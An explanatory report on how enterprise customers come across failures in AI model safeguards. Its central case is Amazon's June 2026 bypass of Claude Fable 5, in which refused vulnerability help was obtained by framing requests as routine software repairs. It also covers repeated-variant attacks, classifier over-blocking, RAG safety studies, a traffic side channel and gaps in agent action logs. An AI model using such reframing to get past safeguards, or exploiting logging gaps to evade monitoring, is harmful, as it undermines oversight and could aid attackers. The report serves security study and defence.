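# Enterprise customers as unofficial testers of AI model safeguards

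## What enterprise customers license and who tests its safeguards

Most companies that use advanced AI license a model from a provider, a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google that develops models and sells access to them. Enterprise customers buy this access under a business contract and may use the model to write software, read documents or answer their own clients. The model comes with safeguards, measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help, for instance with a cyberattack. Customers sometimes find a safeguard that fails, either while testing the model or in daily work. In the main case, from June 2026, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

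### From provider to end user

A model usually passes from its provider to a customer and then to end users. Customers can buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through cloud services run by Amazon (Bedrock), Google (Agent Platform) and Microsoft (Foundry). The customer becomes a deployer, an organisation that uses the model in its own work or products. The end users may be the deployer's employees, or members of the public who have no contract with the provider and may not know which model they are using.

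The provider controls the strongest safeguards, because it trains the model and decides what the filters around it block. The deployer controls who in its organisation may use the model and what instructions the model receives before a user types anything. Anthropic found that safety instructions of this kind on its own chat site improved Claude Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests (*Claude Mythos 5.1 System Card*, 2026). A deployer that builds its own product has to write such instructions itself.

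Cloud companies have less control over the safeguards, but their systems can limit what the provider offers. Anthropic relaxes some safeguards for vetted security teams only if people can review automated warnings of misuse. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Bedrock does not yet support this review, so only Bedrock customers with an exemption from data retention can join the program.

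Who holds the records of a customer's prompts and the model's answers depends on how the customer buys access. Some business customers used to have agreements under which nobody stored these records. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began to require 30 days' storage for its most capable models on every platform. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), the records stay in Amazon's cloud when the customer uses Bedrock and in Google's when it uses the Agent Platform. Anthropic holds them when the customer buys directly or through Claude Platform on AWS, which is separate from Bedrock. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the records. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags a conversation, and each access is entered in a tamper-proof log.

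Many customers in regulated industries found the rule hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement that the company announced in September 2026. The customer can keep the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan the records for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff handle them. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that OpenAI has a comparable system, also built on infrastructure that the customer controls.

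Under this arrangement, the first person to see evidence of a failed safeguard may well work for the customer, and Anthropic's staff need not look at it. The transition also leaves a gap, because Anthropic planned to phase the system in from autumn 2026 and let eligible customers go back to storing nothing in the meantime. Anthropic had argued for storage because the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, where checking each conversation alone will miss it.

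### The layers of protection

An enterprise customer licenses a model together with a particular set of safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the current generation, are the same underlying model. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. The safeguards come in layers because Anthropic expects each of them to fail some of the time.

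Refusal training is the innermost layer. The provider trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests.

Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests to the model and its outputs, and block those they flag as dangerous. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. If a classifier flagged something, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user was notified. Anthropic's early figures showed this happening in under 5% of sessions. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, that version is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but requests to write exploits for them, run penetration tests (authorised break-in attempts) or scan compiled programs still go to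 an Opus model.

Classifiers can block harmless requests or let harmful ones through. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, called the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users. A company whose programmers do ordinary security work will often have requests blocked as a result, and each time it has a legitimate reason to wonder whether the block was right.

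Anthropic also controls access through its Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October 2026. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malicious software, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks on systems, and allows each up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access allows up to 25 and is for testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews applications for this tier with the US government. Approval covers a company's own systems, and security work for clients needs a separate approval. Anthropic does not yet accept products that would let a company's customers prompt the less restricted model themselves.

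In the last layer, providers search stored records for patterns that no single request reveals, and may then suspend an account or retrain a classifier. One common attack, for example, submits hundreds of slightly different versions of the same request until one succeeds, and each version may look harmless on its own.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, so an attacker can move from task to task without starting again. Anthropic adds a minor kind, which gets the user only into the safety margin, where the classifier should have blocked the request but the answer was very unlikely to do harm. Such bypasses are to be expected because the classifiers deliberately block some harmless requests. The category is also convenient for a provider,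 which can acknowledge a bypass while treating it as unimportant. Whether a given bypass is minor is a matter of judgement, and the provider is usually the first to decide.

Anthropic says full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims for its layers of safeguards to make serious jailbreaks slow and difficult enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

### The official testers

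Before and after a release, several groups red-team the safeguards, which means they deliberately attack them to find weaknesses. They do this at the provider's invitation or with its cooperation.

Providers do most safeguard testing themselves. Anthropic's staff ran the majority of the evaluations for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. Some of this work is automated. For Fable 5, an AI attacker tried to complete a short hacking task over 400 turns, going back and starting again whenever a safeguard stopped it. Anthropic also hires crowd workers through outside platforms for tasks that include adversarial testing.

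Anthropic also contracts outside firms to test its safeguards. For Fable 5.1, it commissioned two outside organisations to attack the cybersecurity safeguards, and Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran automated tests. This testing found no jailbreak of critical severity. For Fable 5, an outside partner sent single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The model complied with none of them. This is a good result against known methods and single requests, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would respond to an attacker who invents a new method or works through a long conversation.

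Two government bodies also test the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked the launch version of Fable 5. According to SC Media, it found a jailbreak within a few hours that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and after about two days it had extended the method to harmful multi-step actions, though not to a complete long attack. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's original and revised safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both versions "extraordinarily strong". The company has also promised designated government partners wider access to models and safeguards before release.

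Bounty participants are independent researchers whom a provider rewards for findings within published rules. Anthropic's bounty for Fable 5 involved more than 1,000 hours of testing and produced no universal jailbreak. AISI did not find one either, but it made substantial progress toward one in two days. The testers' skill probably matters more than the number of hours. AISI warned against reading much into its timings because it had limited time and was adapting its methods to a new kind of test.

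Some of this work feeds into a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards and how the developer checks them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. A companion document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, sets out how the company meets Californian and European law. Under it, outside evaluators receive versions of a model with or without its training against harmful requests, and Anthropic says their input contributes to the decision to launch.

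### Why customer testing is unofficial

Customers also test models, but mostly for usefulness, as in the early trials that Anthropic publicised with Fable 5. The payments company Stripe had the model carry out a migration across 50 million lines of code, and the trading firm IMC ran it through its own trading-analysis evaluations. Customers in such trials aren't looking for jailbreaks, though they may find one by accident.

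A bank's engineers might use a model to check the bank's software and notice that a request the classifier blocked goes through when reworded. Nobody asked them to test the classifier, and unlike a contracted firm, they have no agreement on what to test or how far to go, so they cannot be sure whether trying again counts as diligence or misuse. They can keep the discovery to themselves, subject to the bank's contract and the law. If they write to the provider, they may have no promise of a reply. If they instead submit the finding through a bounty programme, they accept its rules and the provider undertakes to review it. After the June episode, Anthropic opened such a programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies.

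The software industry usually handles the engineers' problem through coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), which means telling the vendor first, allowing time for a fix and then publishing. The parties often agree on an embargo, a period in which they keep the weakness from the public. AI has no equally settled custom. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, consulted 49 experts and found that even experienced researchers struggle to work out where to send a report.

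The best reason to care about what customers find comes from the same work. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers and deployers cannot identify every critical flaw themselves, particularly once a system is used in settings that nobody considered during development. Customers use systems in those settings, whereas official testers work from a list of foreseen dangers. Although a single customer is a poor substitute for a red team, thousands of customers will use a system in ways that no red team will test.

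### Project Glasswing

Some companies stand between the two groups. In April 2026 Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company instead offered the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their own systems first. The eleven launch partners were three cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google), the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and Cisco, Apple and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits.

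By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later the existing partners could move to Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 but without the cybersecurity safeguards. In October Anthropic moved Project Glasswing's members into the Specialized Access tier of its verification programme. OpenAI also runs a trusted-access programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how such programmes let AI companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools.

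Unlike ordinary customers, Glasswing partners were selected by Anthropic, have an agreed purpose, and undertake to share what they learn with one another as far as they can. But their task is to find vulnerabilities in software, not in Claude's safeguards, many of which are absent on Mythos. Still, a company that has used the unrestricted model knows what that model can do, so it is better placed than most to notice when Fable does something it should not.

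Several of these partners also have other ties to the provider. Amazon uses Claude, sells it through Bedrock and keeps the retained records of Bedrock customers. It has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and develops its own competing Nova models. Google is also a partner, host and investor, and its Gemini models are among Claude's main rivals. When such a company reports a weakness, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is acting as a worried user, a host protecting its servers or a competitor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also helping Anthropic draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, so some of the companies most likely to find jailbreaks will have helped write the rules for rating them.

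## Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 and its consequences

Amazon's researchers found a way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch in June 2026. The US government restricted the model three days after its release, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. The main events and their dates are well documented, but accounts of what the two sides said to each other come mostly from unnamed officials and company sources, who contradict one another on several points.

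### The release and Amazon's finding

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. The two sides also quarrelled over access to Claude Mythos. Herrera and Nolan (2026) interviewed more than half a dozen people involved for *The week that changed AI*, published in Fortune. They write that the administration approved 111 organisations for Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Citing the Washington Post, they add that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

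Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government the planned release date several times and heard no objection. Anthropic later said it had explicit approval. The company released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. The same day, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced the model to its customers and said it had strong safeguards.

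Meanwhile, Amazon's researchers were testing those safeguards. They found that the model refused direct requests for help with security flaws but gave that help when asked to do routine software repairs.

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the firm's founder Katie Moussouris, is the most detailed public description of the Amazon researchers' paper, which Anthropic had shown her. The researchers worked on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), Moussouris said the paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real software. Anthropic later confirmed that in one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

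### From a phone call to a government order

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought the finding to the government on Thursday, June 11. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he mentioned it during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the possible threat of AI-driven attacks to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and described the jailbreak, but also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the most advanced models, including those of other companies.

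The White House asked the NSA to check. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the agency said it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails. That claim is much broader than anything Moussouris found in the paper, which concerned one kind of task. Officials nevertheless felt they had "proof", according to a White House official quoted in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, Politico's account of the negotiations (Cai and Haslett, 2026).

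On Friday morning Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to decide what to do. Two officials told Politico that they tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and heard that he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false". A person close to the company said that officials first asked for Amodei around noon, that he was on the phone within 75 minutes, and that Anthropic offered other senior people in the meantime.

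Amodei then joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials in various combinations, including Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He assumed there had been a misunderstanding and argued that the bypass was narrow and did not carry the risk of a universal jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

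The two sides describe that day differently. One official told Axios that the administration had talked to Anthropic for hours from early Friday, trying to get it to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both accounts could be true if the early conversations were with other staff, though the company's sources also say that the warning came without earlier notice.

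Lutnick's letter arrived shortly after 5 p.m. Anthropic needed government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's non-American employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans whom the order did not cover. Herrera and Nolan call this the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

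The order's legal basis was unusual. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick that they understood the order to be an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence. They asked which technical evaluations lay behind the decision and what facts supported a finding of "military intelligence end use", the risk that the provision addresses. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI told Fortune that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". In Bullock's view, it relied on powers that were not designed for publicly available AI systems, least of all those that users can reach only through a software interface.

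### How serious the finding was

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, published the administration's version on Saturday, June 13. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) recounts his claim that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government reported a jailbreak while testing Fable 5. Sacks said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. He said the government then issued the order reluctantly and wanted to lift it once Anthropic fixed the problem. He denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the finding.

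Anthropic said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It warned that new releases would practically stop if the government held every company to this standard. A source close to the company denied in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's position "at the outset" was that the issue was not real and that it would do nothing.

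Both sides agree that Anthropic played down the finding and kept the model online until the order came. It is less clear whether Anthropic also refused to fix the problem. That may have made little difference that afternoon, because retraining a safety classifier takes longer than 90 minutes and Anthropic could meet the deadline only by withdrawing the model.

Anthropic and officials disagreed about severity partly because they measured different things. Anthropic considered what the bypass had produced, which was little more than weaker models produce openly, while officials considered what the model behind the safeguards could do. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none exceeded the bar that Mythos had set. Sacks likewise argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. By that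 standard, it matters little that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, because a gap in GPT-5.5's safeguards exposes a weaker model.

Deciding between these views requires knowing whether the same technique would have given users Mythos-level results on harder, unfamiliar software. Amazon's paper could not settle this because its researchers used known and planted flaws.

Moussouris sided firmly with Anthropic. She is a co-author of the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. In a post quoted in *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026), she described the researchers' requests as "Defense Oriented Prompting". She argued that defenders' daily work is finding flaws, repairing them and testing the repairs, so a model that will not help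 with this is of little use to them. She predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence.

Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, which is a reason for some caution, although she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). An administration source objected that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat", but that does not address her argument. Kahn (2026) makes a better objection in Fortune, that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same approach to look for weaknesses in someone else's code. Moussouris says that defence looks a lot like offence in cybersecurity, and she told the Washington Examiner that the researchers were trying to get past Fable 5's guardrails. The model refused the direct request and then helped with an indirect one, which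 it seems fair to call a failed safeguard, even if the help was mild.

On Sunday, June 14, other security experts addressed the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* to Lutnick and Cairncross. It asked the government to lift the order and commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for judging AI risks. SC Media names Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, as the organiser. About 100 people had signed by Monday, and PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* later reported more than 120 signatures. The signatories accepted that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but denied that they are uniquely good at it. They listed GPT-5.5, recent Claude Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi among those that can review code in a similar way.

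Moussouris says her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper when they signed the letter, so it is weak evidence of what Amazon had found. It is still useful evidence of what other models can do, which many of the signers knew from their own work.

An Amazon spokesperson told several outlets that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks because it is a leading cloud provider, and that it does not share the details. Amazon did not confirm that it had tested the model.

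### The re-test and the new classifier

Senior Anthropic engineers flew to Washington that weekend, but the first round of talks ended by Tuesday, June 16, with the order still in place. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, the less protected of the two models, to a vetted group of American organisations. The group comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

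During these weeks Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and ran the same tasks on other models. Many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, among them GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. All eight other models that Anthropic named could match Fable 5 on the single demonstration of an exploit: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7. Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's current lines, so the demonstration can't have been very demanding.

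Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and classed the behaviour as routine defensive work within the safety margin. The re-test supports this for the tasks in Amazon's report, and the open letter's signatories had independently made similar observations. But Anthropic had a great deal at stake in the result, and it named the models without giving their success rates. Like Amazon's test, its comparison relied on easy flaws that every model can find, so it could not measure how much more a strong model would have found in difficult code.

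Anthropic changed the safeguards anyway. It worked with the government to train a new safety classifier that blocks the technique described in the report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The figure covers only this technique and does not measure how well the classifier would handle a new one.

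Amazon's red team helped with the improvements. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, security chief Amy Herzog wrote that the latest guardrails further reduced the risk of misuse. She said their most important objective was to keep adversaries from using the model for "deep vulnerability research," which is more demanding than the activity in the paper. Herzog did not say how serious she thought the original finding was.

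According to Anthropic, the government testers at CAISI thought highly of both the old and the new safeguards. The praise for the old version is striking because the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, had just restricted the model over a weakness in those safeguards. The NSA had apparently reached a less favourable view two weeks earlier. The agencies may have been answering different questions, since a safeguard can be very strong by the standards of the field and still have a gap. This is harder to judge because CAISI's assessment reached the public only through Anthropic.

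The new classifier gave stronger protection, but Anthropic acknowledged that it would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 returned on July 1 on Anthropic's own platforms, and soon afterwards on those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained within days that coding tasks had become more restricted and that the model would not answer basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work.

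Moussouris was right about the drawbacks of a fix but too pessimistic about whether it would work, if a fix means blocking one known technique. The looser rules for Fable 5.1 suggest that Anthropic no longer considered the central behaviour in Amazon's report worth blocking.

### Effects beyond the model

Customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours and did not get it back for almost three weeks, though nothing suggests that more than a handful of them had any part in the dispute. A British MP, Al Carns, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using the model. Politicians elsewhere in Europe said the shutdown showed the need for AI infrastructure that no foreign government can turn off. Other American developers were also affected. *Fable's Return and Fallout* records that OpenAI had to give the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release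 in July.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, feared that AI companies would now be less willing to talk to the government about possible weaknesses. Anthropic, however, promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to let them test the safeguards it builds in response. So if a customer privately tells Anthropic about a serious weakness, the government may hear of it too.

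### What remains uncertain

It is unclear whether the government asked Amazon to test Fable 5. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that the company was responding to an official request for feedback. Five days later, sources told Fortune that Jassy had raised the matter himself on a call about another topic, and Sacks also wrote that the partner had come forward. These accounts are compatible if officials made a general request for views on the model and Amazon's researchers chose to attack its safeguards, or if officials requested feedback after Jassy first mentioned the matter. Neither Amazon nor the government has given a public account that settles the question.

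The date when Anthropic first heard of the finding is also missing. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified" Anthropic, and their order of events implies that this happened before Jassy's call. Three days before their article, Kahn had described the timing as unclear. Anthropic's timeline of June 30 does not mention when it received the report. The company knew of the technique by the night of June 12, when it said that it had reviewed a demonstration. If Amazon began testing after the release, as Fortune reports, Anthropic had at most two days with the finding before the government knew of it. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether the company had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

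Other companies may have complained too. Axios reported that senior officials received calls from Amazon "as well as at least five other companies" on Thursday evening and Friday morning. GeekWire repeated the report but counted Amazon among the "at least five". Axios did not name the others, and it is not known whether they had tested the model themselves, had heard of Amazon's result or had a different worry. Several independent findings would have given the government much stronger grounds for acting than several calls about one paper.

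The most serious open question is whether anyone had misused the technique. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how it gained access. Fortune's summary of the story said the group had used Amazon's jailbreak, but that claim does not appear in Albergotti's article as updated on June 13.

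Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. A person close to Anthropic said in *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* that the government's letter mentions neither China nor SK Telecom, the Korean telecoms company. SK Telecom denies any ties to China. Nobody has published evidence that an attacker used the technique before Anthropic blocked it.

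## How customers find weaknesses in safeguards

Amazon's researchers deliberately attacked Fable 5's safeguards, but most customers test a model to decide which one to buy, to see whether their product is ready to launch or to check that it still works after an update. Some find weaknesses without testing, when they read records of the model's use or when a safeguard blocks an employee's normal work. In each case, the customer has information the provider lacks, such as internal documents, the rules of its industry or the reason for a request.

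### Evaluation before purchase

A company choosing a model can test several candidates with the same questions, under the conditions in which it plans to use them. Each provider knows its own model far better than any buyer does, but it doesn't have the buyer's documents. Those documents matter because many business products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and passes them to the model with the user's question. In a pilot that paired companies with testing firms in Singapore, 13 of the 17 applications used RAG, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2025), the state-owned non-profit that helped run it.

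*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study from the financial data company Bloomberg, examined how retrieved documents affect a model's safeguards. The researchers put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, and had an automated judge rate the answers. Most of the models gave many more unsafe answers when they had documents. For Meta's Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

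Harmful documents rarely explained the unsafe answers. In about 95% of cases, none of the five paragraphs contained a harmful answer, and Llama-3-8B gave more than four-fifths of its unsafe answers when the documents were harmless. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, and sometimes it added dangerous knowledge of its own, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse a bare question, and that this does not carry over well to summarising sources.

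Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions when they had no documents. When they were given harmless documents, the rate rose to 7.8% for Llama-2-7B, 7.9% for Llama-3-8B and 0.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A buyer who ran only the test without documents would have thought the three equally safe. Google's Gemma-7B seemed safe in both tests, but it also refused 22% of a set of harmless questions, so some of its apparent safety was an inability to do the job. All eleven models are now old and their rates are a poor guide to current ones, but a buyer can repeat the comparison on its own documents.

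Comparing providers can also expose a weakness they share. Most AI services send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words, but anyone watching the network can still see the size and timing of each piece. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether these patterns reveal the subject of a conversation. They collected traffic from 28 models on 11 companies' services and trained classifiers to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from thousands of unrelated ones. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a scale where 100% means perfect separation.

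This weakness could let an internet provider or a government learn what a law firm's staff are asking about. It is not a jailbreak, because it does not help anyone get dangerous answers. Some models were available from two hosts and had different results on each. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, scored 98.0% on OpenAI's own service and 89.7% on Microsoft's. The leak therefore depends partly on how the host delivers the answers, which an AI provider will miss if it tests only the model.

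McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and held back publication until November. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft put fixes in place between August and October, while some providers declined and several never replied. None of the three defences the researchers tried closed the leak completely.

### Red teaming the finished product

A finished product combines the model with instructions, databases, filters and other software, and often only the deployer can test all of it together. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's red team had carried out by October 2024. They warn that an attack that works on a model alone may fail against the product, and that testing only the model will miss weaknesses elsewhere. One product had an outdated video-processing component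 that might have let an attacker reach internal systems. In another operation, the team combined weaknesses in several parts of a system to extract users' private data.

Few customers could do the same work as Microsoft, which both provides and deploys AI models and has had a red team since 2018. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often work as well as technically advanced ones, and sometimes better, so a customer with no specialist team could find at least some weaknesses.

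A deployer also knows what counts as harm in its own business. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model could help with creative writing or summarise patients' records, and that its failures would have very different consequences in each case. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the second of Bloomberg's studies, describes in detail what counts as harm in finance. Its list of risks includes revealing inside information, suggesting trades that manipulate a market and giving investment advice where a firm should stay impartial.

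Bloomberg held four red-teaming events on systems that answer financial questions from retrieved material such as news and company filings. The participants had backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance. They produced 10,400 inputs, of which trained reviewers labelled 5,898 unsafe. The systems returned 7,340 outputs, of which 772 were unsafe. Gehrmann and colleagues ran four open-source safety classifiers, or guardrails, on these inputs and outputs. At their default settings, the classifiers caught between 7% and 22% of the unsafe inputs and between 1% and 12% of the unsafe outputs.

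Poor results on inside information are unsurprising because the developers built these classifiers for general dangers such as violence and hate speech, but the classifiers also did badly on those dangers. Llama Guard 3's developers reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 on their own test, but it scored 0.34 on comparable content from Bloomberg's events.

The experiment concerned add-on filters, not the safeguards that come with a commercial model such as Claude. A provider also might not regard unsuitable investment advice as a failure of its safeguards, even though an investment firm could break the law by giving it. Many of the weaknesses that customers find are probably serious for one industry but not on the provider's list of dangers.

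Studies from 2026 cover more industries but give fewer numbers. Singapore made its pilot scheme permanent, and by May 2026 the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) lists the latest 13 pairs of deployers and testing firms. Changi General Hospital and Guardrails AI tested a chatbot that gives junior doctors guidance on diagnosis and doses. Kasikorn Business-Technology Group and Vulcan tested an internal chatbot in Thai, in English, in a mixture of the two and in Thai written in Roman letters. The company knows how its own staff type, so it can test forms that a provider testing only in standard Thai and English may miss.

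Providers and customers can also test together. Google and three Singapore government agencies spent about four months from August 2025 testing computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a computer for the user. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* says they chose three uses with different levels of risk, including quality checks on government software. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains But Also Significant Risks* reports that the results, released in May 2026, included security vulnerabilities and privacy concerns. Joint testing lets the provider see how its model works on the customer's own tasks, which it otherwise rarely can.

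### Regression tests after a model change

A regression test repeats an old test to check that an update has not broken anything. Gehrmann and colleagues recommend that companies keep their red-teaming material for regression tests. A customer that has kept this material can rerun the prompts whenever the provider replaces the model or retrains a classifier. The provider runs its own regression tests but does not have the customer's prompts or connected software, so it may not notice when a customer's product starts answering a request it used to refuse.

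Safeguards can change quickly. A company that repeated its launch-week tests on each later version of Fable 5 would probably have seen the number of blocked coding requests rise and then fall. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a fix can introduce new risks, and they favour repeated rounds of attacking and fixing over a single test.

One run of each prompt is not enough, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a bypass works in 1% of attempts, a customer that tries it 50 times has only about a 40% chance of seeing it work. The customer could easily conclude that an update had fixed the weakness when the bypass had just failed by chance, or blame the update for a weakness that already existed. Deployers publish very little about their regression tests, so it is hard to say how often these tests find a failed safeguard.

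### Review of production logs

Production logs record what real users asked and what the model did. The provider may be able to see the prompts and answers, depending on who stores them. The customer can also check them against its own systems to see, for instance, whether an AI agent changed a client's record or sent an email.

Activity logs can be incomplete. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, gave an agent a tool that could run many operations at once. The agent carried out 86% of its 1,283 actions through that tool. The logs recorded each batch as a single call, so a reviewer who counted log entries would have missed most of what the agent did.

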